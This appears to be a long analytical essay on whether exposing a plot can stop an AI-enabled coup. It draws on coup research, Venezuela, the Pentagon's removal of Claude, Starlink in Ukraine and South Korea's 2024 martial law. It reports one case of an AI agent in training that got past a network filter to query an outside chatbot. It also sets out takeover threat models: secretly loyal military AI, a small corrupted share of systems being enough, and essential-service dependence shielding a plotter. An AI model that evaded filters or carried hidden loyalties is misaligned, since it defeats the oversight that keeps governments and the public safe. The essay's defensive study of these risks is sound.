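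Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, opposed the 1991 Soviet coup from the Russian parliament building. A crowd had gathered outside, but he had far fewer armed men than the plotters and would have lost a battle. Yet the plotters did not look likely to win. The Soviet vice-president's hands shook during the plotters' televised press conference, and that evening the state news showed Yeltsin denouncing the coup from the top of a tank.

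In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that soldiers were leaving them in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but it also influenced the plotters, who became almost certain that their troops would disobey them. They called off a planned attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup was over by 21 August.

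The plotters had tanks in the capital and the president under guard, but they had not reached the point of no return, because their orders had to pass through soldiers who could refuse and their own willingness to continue depended on what they thought those soldiers would do. Yeltsin won partly by exaggerating, and a plotter can do the same. Forethought points out that if officers come to rely on one AI system for strategic advice, whoever controls it could have every copy advise them to support a coup at the same moment. This would have the same effect as the general's meeting, but across the whole army.

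Critics doubt that expectations explain as much as Singh thinks. Sutton notes that Singh's statistical case rests on only two correlations, with the plotters' rank and with the outcomes of earlier coups. Generals may succeed more often simply because they command more troops. Beth Rabinowitz, reviewing the book for The Strategy Bridge, cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the messages but loyal middle-ranking officers still arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, rebel soldiers seized the state broadcaster and declared victory, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh replied in On the Media that the rebels had left another channel running and had made a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement when a general should have appeared on camera.

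Orbach, a historian, objects that Singh leaves out ideology. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down. Most Japanese regarded him as divine, so even officers who sympathised with the rebels could no longer support them. Orbach also thinks Singh's sample, which starts in 1950, and his seven Ghanaian cases make the results look more general than they are.

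These criticisms count against the claim that soldiers care only about who will win. They don't refute the narrower claim that a minority can take a state if most of the others stand aside, which is the claim that matters for an AI power grab. They also suggest that evidence of a plot may do more good if it reaches an emperor or a respected general early than if it is posted on a website, because such a person can settle what thousands of soldiers expect of one another. This advantage would disappear if machines replaced the soldiers, unless someone had built the machines to obey that person.

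### What counts as a successful coup

The Moscow plotters held power for three days, and researchers count their coup as a failure. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, treat a coup as successful if its perpetrators seize and hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in that period, of which almost half (227) succeeded. *Coups and regimes* gives later totals of 491 attempts and 245 successes. Powell and Thyne still apply the rule. They provisionally added a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their data and said they would record its outcome within a week.

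They admit that a week is "somewhat arbitrary", but anyone can check whether seven days have passed. The alternative would be to ask whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but plotters rarely reveal what they want. After a coup in Mauritania in 2005, the leaders held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

Under the rule, a junta that falls on the eighth day still counts as a success, so the rule measures whether plotters survive the first week, not whether they become entrenched. The success rate of one half also does not show how much early exposure helps to stop coups, because Powell and Thyne include only attempts in which the plotters openly moved to take power. They removed 167 supposed coups from the earlier lists they merged because nobody had made an open attempt, and any evidence that early exposure often stops coups would be among those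 cases. Most were plots and rumours, such as an alleged conspiracy in Haiti in 2000 that ended with the arrest of eight senior police officers.

There was good reason to remove alleged plots, because governments invent plots to justify repression. These inventions also make it harder for an honest whistleblower to be believed, since people will be slower to trust a real warning in a country where the president regularly announces that he has foiled a conspiracy.

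The definition also leaves out the people most likely to attempt a covert AI power grab. In this dataset, a coup is an attempt by the military or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the chief executive. This excludes a self-coup, in which a president already in office seizes more power, and Powell and Thyne removed 52 of these. It also excludes an attempt by the head of an AI company, who does not belong to the state apparatus. The figure of one half is therefore a poor guide to either person's chances.

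### Venezuela after the 2024 election

A successful self-coup can also survive exposure for a long time. Davidson considers Venezuela the best example of a complete self-coup. The country was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. *Coups and regimes* counts 13 attempts by its army to change the government by force since 1950, none of them successful. Hugo Chávez led one in 1992, which according to Singh had wide support but failed because the plotters sent a garbled message. Chávez later won a presidential election, and Nicolás Maduro succeeded him.

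Maduro stood for re-election on 28 July 2024. The electoral authority declared him the winner with just over half of the vote, but did not publish the results from individual polling stations. Venezuela's voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses can keep a copy. The opposition had organised witnesses across the country, and within days it published online the sheets from more than four fifths of the machines. These showed its candidate, Edmundo González, with about two thirds of the vote and Maduro with about 30%.

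The evidence was about as strong as it could be, because anyone could look up the tally sheet from their own polling station, and everyone knew that millions of others could do the same. People protested in many cities, and the security forces arrested around two thousand of them. The defence minister and senior commanders publicly declared their loyalty to Maduro. González went into exile in Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

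Singh's theory explains why such strong evidence achieved so little. The tally sheets created common knowledge that Maduro had lost, but a colonel thinking of changing sides needed to know what other colonels would do, which the sheets did not show. The commanders' declarations gave him that information, and they all backed Maduro. Many senior officers also stood to lose positions in the government and state companies, and military counter-intelligence watched for dissent. In Peru, by contrast, the armed forces kept quiet for a week after the video of the bribe came out, so officers and politicians could suppose that Fujimori might be finished.

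Research on protest movements also finds that the security forces matter a great deal. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later reported, in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded. In the 2011 study, campaigns did much better when members of the security forces defected. Some defections may be a result of a campaign's likely success, since soldiers who want to be on the winning side will desert a government that already looks doomed. But protest also works partly by giving soldiers a reason to refuse orders, which only helps if they are able to refuse.

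Maduro's rule ended on 3 January 2026, 17 months after the election, when American forces seized him in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. González did not immediately take office, because Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. The tally sheets contributed little to Maduro's removal. By August 2024, further proof of the fraud would probably not have made Venezuelans much more likely to remove him themselves. A foreign power with a much stronger army could still do so, but the United States chose when to act and had its own reasons.

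### What automation changes

Even in Venezuela, any officer could have changed his mind at any time, and Maduro had to keep paying, watching and flattering people to prevent it. A machine loyal to the plotters doesn't estimate q. In the game above, if a fleet of such machines replaces Colonel B, the fleet backs the plotters whatever A does and whatever the newspapers print. That gives A a strong reason to join too, so automating one unit changes how the human units behave.

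Davidson observes that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal to it too, so a president who planned a coup would get little help from them. Once robots replace them, he can openly insist, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey him. Davidson thinks such an army would go against the intention of the Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text would make it illegal. The president might never have to fire a shot, since he could ignore the courts a little more each month and send drones to disperse protesters.

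Automation also weakens a check on rulers after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it ran the country. That government needed those people's work, but a ruler with AI workers would not.

A single software update could turn a thousand loyal robots against the plotter at once, whereas turning a division of soldiers would require persuading thousands of people. The plotter therefore has to control the updates, the communication links and the keys. Whether responders could take these away after the plot is exposed depends largely on how deeply the robots' loyalty is embedded and on who runs the computers that support it.

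### Could a tenth be enough?

Davidson argues that a plotter could take over with only 10% of military systems secretly loyal to her if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Singh makes a similar argument about human soldiers, who stand aside because they are unsure of one another. The machines would do so because their designers told them to.

The claim depends on how many of the 90% really do nothing. Take 100 equally strong units, of which 10 are loyal to the plotter, and let r be the share of the other 90 that resists. The resisters match her force when

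90r = 10, so r = 1/9, or about 11%

If 22% of the other units resist, they outnumber hers two to one. To avoid being outnumbered, she needs almost nine tenths of them to stay out of it, which is hard to achieve with a human army once the press has reported the story.

Machines may meet this condition more easily because they share software. Suppose each of the 90 units has a 20% chance of resisting. If the chances are independent, as they might roughly be for human commanders who can't communicate, about 18 units will resist on average, and there is a 98% chance that more than 10 will, leaving the plotter outnumbered. Now suppose all 90 run the same program, which has a 20% chance of making them resist. The average is still 18, but either all 90 resist or none do, so the plotter wins 80% of the time.

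Well-meaning designers may have added the rule that makes the 90% stand still in order to prevent coups. A machine that stays inactive when the authorities disagree about the law helps neither a plotter nor the government. Designers could instead tell it to defend the lawful government on its own judgement. It would then have to work out which side is lawful, perhaps within minutes and from forged messages, and a mistake could start the civil war that the rule was supposed to prevent. Inaction may therefore be the sensible choice, even though it lowers the share that a plotter needs.

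Much therefore depends on whether a lawful commander can end the inaction. A timely warning would help the defence minister a lot if she could give the 90% a valid order, but hardly at all if the machines treated every order in a crisis as suspect, because she would then have to rely on whatever human forces remained. Davidson's example is too short to settle this. It also leaves out the police, who may be human and armed, and the location of the loyal 10%, though units in the capital would matter more than the same number on a distant border.

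Davidson doesn't know how hard this would be for the head of an AI company, but thinks it might be too hard. He thinks armies will probably have "hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of different bits of equipment", rather than a general-purpose model that controls every drone directly. The plotter's models would have to help design these systems and make enough of them controllable in the process. Contractors may have people or other AI systems review the designs. Military security services already look for foreign tampering, and could find the plotter's tampering too.

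His 10% argument makes these doubts less reassuring. Suppose an army has 300 equally important systems and each hidden loyalty has a 3% chance of discovery, independently of the others. If the plotter has to corrupt all 300, the chance that every loyalty stays hidden is 0.97³⁰⁰, or about 0.01%. If 30 are enough, the chance is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. The plotter would also choose the 30 with the weakest reviews. The chances would not actually be independent, since an investigator who finds one hidden loyalty will know what to look for in the other systems. That helps the defenders if they find one before the plotter acts. But Forethought warns that systems that one project's AI designed in a hurry may reuse the same software, and then a few flaws could compromise most of them.

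Variety among systems does less to hinder a president, because officials may openly write obedience to him into every contract.

### How automated armies are

All of this concerns armies that do not yet exist. According to Forethought, the military AI of 2025 was designed to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for making sure its use was legal. American policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 calls for designs that allow commanders and operators an appropriate level of judgement over the use of force, which could include a weapon that picks its own target after a person has decided to launch it.

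Machines have taken over some of the fighting in the war in Ukraine, but they still need many people. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with ground robots and drones instead of infantry. Operators controlled the machines remotely. Other people had armed them, charged them and brought them to the front, and officers had planned the attack. The brigade could not have attacked if its members had refused.

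For now, then, a plotter who secretly controlled a tenth of an army's autonomous systems would control far less than a tenth of its strength. Most of the rest would be people, whom code could not disable. They might still fail to act for the reasons Singh describes, but exposing the plot can affect those reasons.

The people who remain in a partly automated army could stop a power grab even if there are few of them. Suppose the plotter's vehicles can run for two days before they need fuel and repairs, and human mechanics provide both. The mechanics don't have to know about the plot, so it can stay secret until she strikes. She then has two days to convince them that she has won. If they doubt it, they can stop work without facing the vehicles in battle, and she will not hold power for the seven days that Powell and Thyne require of a successful coup. If robots did the refuelling too, the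 point of no return would come earlier even if the army bought no more weapons, so an investigator who counted only armed robots could miss the change.

The plotter could threaten the mechanics who maintain the machines, and a few frightened people can keep many machines running. She could also stockpile fuel and spare parts. Her dependence on human maintenance therefore only gives others more time to respond.

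### Several suppliers and divided command

Governments could delay the point of no return by buying military AI systems from several suppliers. Davidson thinks that if a rival AI company's systems controlled half of the military, it would be much less clear that the head of one company could pull off a coup. But even with four equal suppliers, each would provide 25% of the machines, well above the 10% he considers enough for a coup when the other machines do nothing. A second or third supplier therefore helps much less if its machines freeze in a crisis.

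Having several suppliers would, however, make exposing a plot more useful. If a leaked log shows that one company's vehicles are loyal to its chief executive, a ministry that buys only from that company can trust none of its vehicles and has no replacements. A ministry that buys equally from four suppliers can ground the disloyal quarter of its fleet or, if those vehicles no longer obey, send the rest against them. This works only if the other suppliers did not use the plotter's AI to design their systems, which is why Forethought wants the design work to draw on AI from several independent projects.

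Having several suppliers does not protect against a president who lawfully commands all the machines. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or require the approval of several senior officers, perhaps with a judicial veto. This would restore part of the check that human soldiers used to provide, since a few officers could refuse an order even if the robots couldn't. A president who can replace those officers could remove much of this check, but he would have to replace them visibly and before attempting a coup.

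Divided command can also make it harder to stop a power grab that is already under way. A rule that requires five signatures slows down a president who wants to send robots against parliament, but also a defence minister who wants to send them to protect it. Governments could require many signatures to use machines inside the country and only one to make them stand down. But a plotter who obtained that one signature could disarm the other 90% instead of having to hope that they default to inaction. Requiring two signatures from different institutions, such as the defence ministry and a court, would make this harder. It would also delay the response until a judge could be reached, possibly at night and with the plotter in control of the telephone network.

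## AI infrastructure that cannot be switched off or replaced

The head of an AI developer may be able to protect herself without armed force if essential services depend on her company's models. Suppose the models schedule hospital operations, screen card payments, keep foreign hackers out of the power grid and plan the army's fuel deliveries, and nothing else can yet do this work. A newspaper then proves that the models are secretly loyal to her. The cabinet believes the story, and the police are willing to arrest her. But if the government switches the models off, patients will die within days and shops will stop taking cards. If it arrests her and leaves the models running, they may sabotage the services. So the ministers hesitate, even though they know about the secret loyalty and have the stronger force.

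Someone who secretly controls the AI systems behind a country's essential services doesn't have to threaten anyone. Each day, waiting one more day looks less harmful than an outage, even to a minister who thinks that waiting a month will end constitutional government. Cutting off the services would probably hurt her, because she needs the public to tolerate her, so the country's dependence protects her best while the services run smoothly.

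### Unable or unwilling

Some writers on AI risk distinguish a hard point of no return from a soft one. At the hard point, AI systems are powerful enough to stop people from turning them off. At the soft point, people still could turn them off but no longer want to, because the economy, the armed forces or even their love lives depend on them. These writers expect the soft point to come first and to be about as hard to reverse as the hard one. A mild case of this reluctance occurred in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on releasing GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users because the public liked it.

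Some critics say that the soft point has obviously passed already. That may be true of AI as a whole, which no large country seems likely to give up, but a government facing a plot only has to switch off one provider. Another objection is that political will can recover. Those who draw the distinction reply that institutions may become so captive that nobody in them has an independent will to govern. One critic still thought that a single determined leader could supply the will. China's president, for example, could order a secret study of how to stop a dangerous AI and then get the country to support the plan. This would be harder in a democracy, although mass unemployment might bring an anti-AI government to power if there were time for an election.

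Another critic placed the point of no return at the moment when even the people in charge have lost the ability either to detect that an AI system is misaligned or to do anything about it. This version is the most useful for a covert power grab because it distinguishes being unaware of the problem from being unable to stop it, and exposure only fixes the lack of awareness.

The soft point seems easier to reverse than the hard one. Ministers who wouldn't risk nine months without a payment system might risk a weekend without one, so a government can make itself more willing to switch off the AI by shortening the outage that would follow.

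### The replacement-time test

Let P be the time a state needs to replace a provider, and F the time it can function without that provider. The government can switch the provider off without losing essential services if

P ≤ F

Suppose replacing the plotter's models takes nine months, or 39 weeks, and essential services last three weeks without them. The country would then face 36 weeks without working hospitals or payments, and a cabinet might well prefer the plotter to that. Now suppose the government has kept a second supplier connected to the same services, with trained staff, that can take over in two weeks. The replacement time, P, falls to two weeks, which is less than the three weeks that services can last, so ministers can switch the plotter's models off as soon as they believe the newspaper.

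The second supplier may not have enough computers to do all the work at once. If it needs ten weeks to find them, the services will fail seven weeks too early. A stored older model, which the government keeps on its own machines, could help to fill the gap. Suppose it can do a share s of the essential work, and that services collapse once the backlog reaches three weeks' worth of work. The backlog grows by 1 − s weeks' worth every week, so

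F = 3 / (1 − s)

A stored model that does half the work extends F to six weeks, and one that does 80% extends it to 15 weeks. Extending F to the full 39 weeks would require a model that does about 92% of the work.

| Preparation | P (weeks) | F (weeks) | Weeks without essential services |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 3 | 36 |
| Second supplier, ready to take over | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second supplier, short of computers | 10 | 3 | 7 |
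| Stored model that does 80% of the work | 39 | 15 | 24 |
| Stored model and the supplier short of computers | 10 | 15 | 0 |

A stored model and a second supplier can therefore be enough together even if neither is enough alone, provided that the plotter hasn't tampered with the stored model or the supplier's. The backlog formula suits tax offices and payments better than intensive care, where patients can't wait. A hospital would have to give the stored model its most urgent work and cancel most of the rest.

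The time an institution can run without its AI will probably shrink as people get used to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and workers have less reason to invest in human skill at it, even before a machine has taken it over. A hospital that no longer trains schedulers can't go back to manual scheduling in an emergency. If the time an institution can run without its AI starts at 60 weeks and halves every year, then after about seven months it will be shorter than the 39 weeks needed for a replacement. With a second supplier that needs only ten weeks, that won't happen for about two and a half years. The second supplier therefore postpones the point of no return by roughly two years, even if nobody does anything about the plot itself.

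### Cotra's argument

Replacing the plotter's AI may not help if it is far stronger than everyone else's. Ajeya Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that states could come to need one company's AI to defend themselves against that same AI.

Police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and societies may come to need AI for similar reasons. AI can now find so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to repair them in time. Auditors may need it to detect subtle fraud, and citizens may need it to filter propaganda. If small drones can hunt down anyone anywhere, the police may need drones too. Eventually every army would depend on AI for protection from other countries' AI-run armies.

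This would be precarious even with many equal suppliers, but Cotra's main worry is a fast-widening lead. When AI does most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months can turn into a huge difference in ability. To take invented numbers, suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 19% more capable than theirs. If automated research makes capability double every month, the same three months put the leader ahead by a factor of eight. Ordinary institutions and all the other companies' models might then be useless as a defence, and people would have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", as Cotra puts it. (Claude is the AI model made by Anthropic.)

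The leading company could sell its AI to the police and the army. If it had trained that AI to obey its chief executive, the government would resemble one staffed by foreign double agents. The company could also keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the army. Under the replacement test, P would be infinite until a rival caught up, because no equivalent AI would exist.

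In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their best models first to automate AI research, which favours whoever is already ahead. They also expect companies to release less to the public for competitive reasons, so the lead could widen without outsiders noticing.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that this has not already happened. Cotra herself writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for an open-weight model. Hugging Face used an open-weight model against OpenAI's agents, so at least one victim could defend itself without OpenAI's help.

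These scores cover only models that outsiders can test, and reports of much stronger unreleased models suggest that the real gap may be larger. The agents that Hugging Face faced also were not trying to seize power. But defenders may not need an equal model, because they can take a machine off the network or read their own source code, and the attacker may be unable to do either. Cotra's argument is best read as a warning about what would follow from a sudden lead. No such lead was visible in late 2026.

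Cotra doubts that anyone could keep several companies permanently tied, and a tighter race would leave them less time for safety work. She prefers two rules, and a third party would have to verify compliance with both. The first would require a company to sell outsiders any model it uses internally. This would shorten P, because rivals and governments could buy what the leader has, but it would also put dangerous cyber capabilities on the market sooner. The second would require a company to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them differently.

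### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic gives some idea of how long it takes to replace an AI system. According to the BBC, the government had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose tools it deployed for classified work. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the negotiations broke down.

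On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government later narrowed the contractor ban to cover only their defence work.

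Hegseth allowed six months for the removal. CBS News reported that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. An internal memo of 6 March allowed exemptions only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The Pentagon evidently thought that P might be longer than F for some tasks.

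Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces how the deadline to stop using Anthropic's products moved. Hegseth's announcement gave six months, which would have ended on 27 August. The March memo allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo in April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September. The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the first order and 39 days after the original deadline.

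Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that installing a different model would take minutes, but that retraining people who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer. Claude also ran inside Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, where analysts used language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such systems "are not just plug and play". Contractors also had to find Claude before they could remove it, because one company's software often relies on another's, and a user may not know that Claude is part of it.

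Some of the delay was bureaucratic. The Air Force took a month and a half after the April memo to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. A government that had just discovered a coup would presumably issue orders faster, so seven months may overstate how long an emergency replacement would take.

In other ways, replacing Claude was easier than replacing an AI system during a coup would be. Anthropic discussed a smooth transition with the department and kept supplying Claude in the meantime, and other developers were ready to take over. The department used Claude until the end, so it never had to find out how long it could work without it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, so the department was also at war for part of that time. The BBC's sources said that staff were still using Claude in operations against Iran in the week before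 the department said it had stopped. They had also kept using Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with advanced cyber skills, throughout the dispute. Officials had called Anthropic a danger to national security but still thought its best model worth having, which is a small example of the dependence Cotra fears.

The accounts of the final months don't fully agree. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven. Both may be right if the last uses lay elsewhere, but an outsider can't tell how complete the replacement was at any given time, which a government trying to escape from a plotter's AI would need to know.

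Michael also said that relying solely on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The department has since signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, so replacing the next supplier should take less time. The department could measure how much less by switching off one supplier for a weekend. This exercise would also uncover some of the hidden dependencies and give a first estimate of F.

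### What the courts said about excluding a supplier

Anthropic sued in two courts over its designation as a "supply chain risk", and the courts disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company in March and again in August. In the second ruling she called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and held that the designation was unlawful under one statute. The federal appeals court in Washington, which considered a different statute, refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

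On 25 September the Washington court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing work the department considered necessary. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said that its actions were what mattered. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought this statute, like the other one, required malicious intent.

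In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

If the September ruling stands, it could speed up the response to a real plot. A defence ministry could exclude a suspect company without first proving that its chief executive wanted to seize power, which might take months. But a president planning a self-coup could use the same authority to exclude a supplier whose models refuse illegal orders. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which seventeen former officials raised a broader concern, that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that had fallen out of favour.

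### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine has had much less choice of suppliers than the Pentagon. Soon after Russia invaded in February 2022, Elon Musk's company SpaceX began supplying terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet network. Ukrainian units came to rely on it to fly drones, direct artillery and talk to one another. That September, Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend coverage to Sevastopol in occupied Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk commanded no troops, but his control of Starlink gave him a veto over the operation. He refused the request, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

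Starlink also gives a rough idea of F. On 24 July 2025 a software failure interrupted the network worldwide for about two and a half hours. Ukraine's drone commander said it was down along the entire front and that some missions had to go ahead without live video, so F was close to zero for those crews. Ukraine had a second supplier, the European company Eutelsat, but in the spring of 2025 Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in the country, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. It could have replaced perhaps a fiftieth of the network at short notice.

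Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, and added that he would never do so. Ukraine had little choice but to believe him. Washington could still put pressure on him, because SpaceX is an American company with large government contracts. A plotter who makes her own government dependent on her might face no higher authority that could pressure her.

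### When a developer stops its own models

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a leading developer could still halt its strongest systems. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training it uses to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, broadly defined. It later shelved a planned release.

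So, as far as anyone could see, these models had not reached the hard point of no return. The pauses also delayed OpenAI in a close race, which suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always make a company unwilling to stop.

The September measure is limited evidence of how much a country depends on AI. The press understood it mainly as a pause in training the latest models, so few hospitals or banks can have relied on what stopped. OpenAI's managers also wanted the pause. In a covert power grab, the person with the authority to order one would be the plotter, and her engineers would have to stop the models against her will, using passwords she might already have revoked.

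### Cutting the power

If the company won't stop its models, a government can try to cut off their electricity. A large AI data centre uses hundreds of megawatts, which is hard to hide or to replace quickly. Disconnecting it from the grid may take a few hours. Batteries will keep it running for minutes, and diesel generators perhaps for a day or two unless someone delivers more fuel. Some sites have their own gas turbines, so the government would also have to close the pipeline. Cutting off the power is still much quicker than replacing a supplier. Unlike bombing, it leaves the building intact and lets the government restore the power if the evidence of a power grab turns out to be forged.

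But cutting the power would take AI away from the hospitals as well as the plotter. It would not shorten P or lengthen F, so a cabinet that didn't dare to order the models switched off has no more reason to cut their power. It would help if the company's own researchers and the public were served from separate buildings. The government could then shut down the plotter's research and planning while the payment system kept running. But companies tend to move work between sites, so officials would need inspectors who already knew what was running where before the crisis began.

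A plotter could also keep copies of the model abroad. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in about 13 minutes. Running the copy still takes specialised chips, so a plotter who loses her main data centres may keep the model but be able to do much less work with it. This could stop her from designing new weapons, though perhaps not from operating the ones she has. Vehicles that carry their own chips may not need a data centre.

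A plotter who has prepared for a power cut will have computing capacity in several countries. Her own government would then need foreign governments to cut power at the same time, and some might hesitate because their hospitals also use her models.

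## Courts, legislatures and regulators that can no longer act

Officials usually need a law that allows them to arrest a chief executive or cut off her data centre, and often a judge's permission. If the plotter is a president, he commands the police, so a court or a parliament may be the only body that can lawfully stop him.

### From lawsuit to enforced order

Suppose a newspaper reports that an army is about to receive vehicles secretly designed to obey the head of an AI developer, and the defence ministry does nothing. A court can stop the delivery only if someone is entitled to sue. In US federal courts, that person needs standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A rival manufacturer that lost the contract might have standing, but a citizen who fears for the constitution usually doesn't, because everyone else shares the same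 injury.

Secrecy makes it harder to establish standing to sue. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a secret surveillance programme by five votes to four, because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that anyone was watching them. That June, Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records under another programme. As a Verizon customer, the American Civil Liberties Union could now sue, and it did so within a week. An appeals court didn't find the programme unlawful until 23 months after the leak.

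A judge then has to order a halt before she knows all the facts. American federal judges can do this within hours, even without hearing from the defendant, but such an order normally lasts 14 days. A longer order requires evidence, much of which may be on the plotter's servers, and the defendant can ask a higher court to suspend it.

After a judge orders a delivery stopped, somebody in the ministry has to cancel it. If nobody does, the judge can fine or jail officials for contempt, but the marshals who would make the arrests belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. That hardly matters if the plotter runs a company and the president wants her stopped, but if the president is the plotter, enforcing the order depends on his own employees.

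### Seoul, 3 and 4 December 2024

A parliament can act without anyone bringing a case, and can do so within hours if its members can reach the chamber. South Korea's president may declare martial law to meet a military threat or keep order, but must lift it if a majority of the National Assembly's members demand it, according to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. The Assembly has 300 members, so a majority is 151.

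President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024, claiming that "anti-state forces" threatened the country. The Associated Press timeline in Newsday gives the time as 10:29 p.m., while Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024) gives it as 10:23. According to the Thai PBS World account, the main opposition party called an emergency session at 10:40, and the leader of Yoon's own party joined the call to annul the decree.

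Martial law took effect at 11 p.m. Riot police held back the crowds gathering outside the Assembly. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey there, asked citizens to come and help, and climbed over a fence. At 11:28 the military announced that it was suspending political activity. By about midnight more than 150 lawmakers had reached the Assembly, but police and soldiers were keeping many of them out of the chamber.

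At 12:24 a.m., soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building of South Korea's National Assembly, while aides piled furniture in the corridors to slow them, according to The Korea Times (2024). The speaker, who had also climbed a fence, opened the session at 12:35. At 1:02, just over two and a half hours after President Yoon declared martial law, the lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end it, and the security forces began to leave within minutes. Yoon announced the withdrawal at about 4:20, and his cabinet lifted martial law ten minutes later.

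South Korea's Constitutional Court later credited the National Assembly's vote to lift martial law to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who did their duties passively, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) reports that one colonel refused three times to let the special forces' helicopters into Seoul's airspace because nobody had given him a clear mission, and that his refusals delayed them by over 40 minutes. A brigade commander kept his men's live ammunition in his own possession.

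The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, said the defence minister had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, and that he had judged the order illegal and defied it (Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024)). He testified that Yoon had also given him such an order. Yoon denied this in court (JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025)), but the Constitutional Court found that he had told commanders to break down the door and pull out the people inside.

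The soldiers' resistance was limited. A lawmaker told The Korea Times (2024) that troops sent to the election commission had stalled by eating instant noodles at a nearby shop, but the court found that troops at the commission had controlled access, taken the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system.

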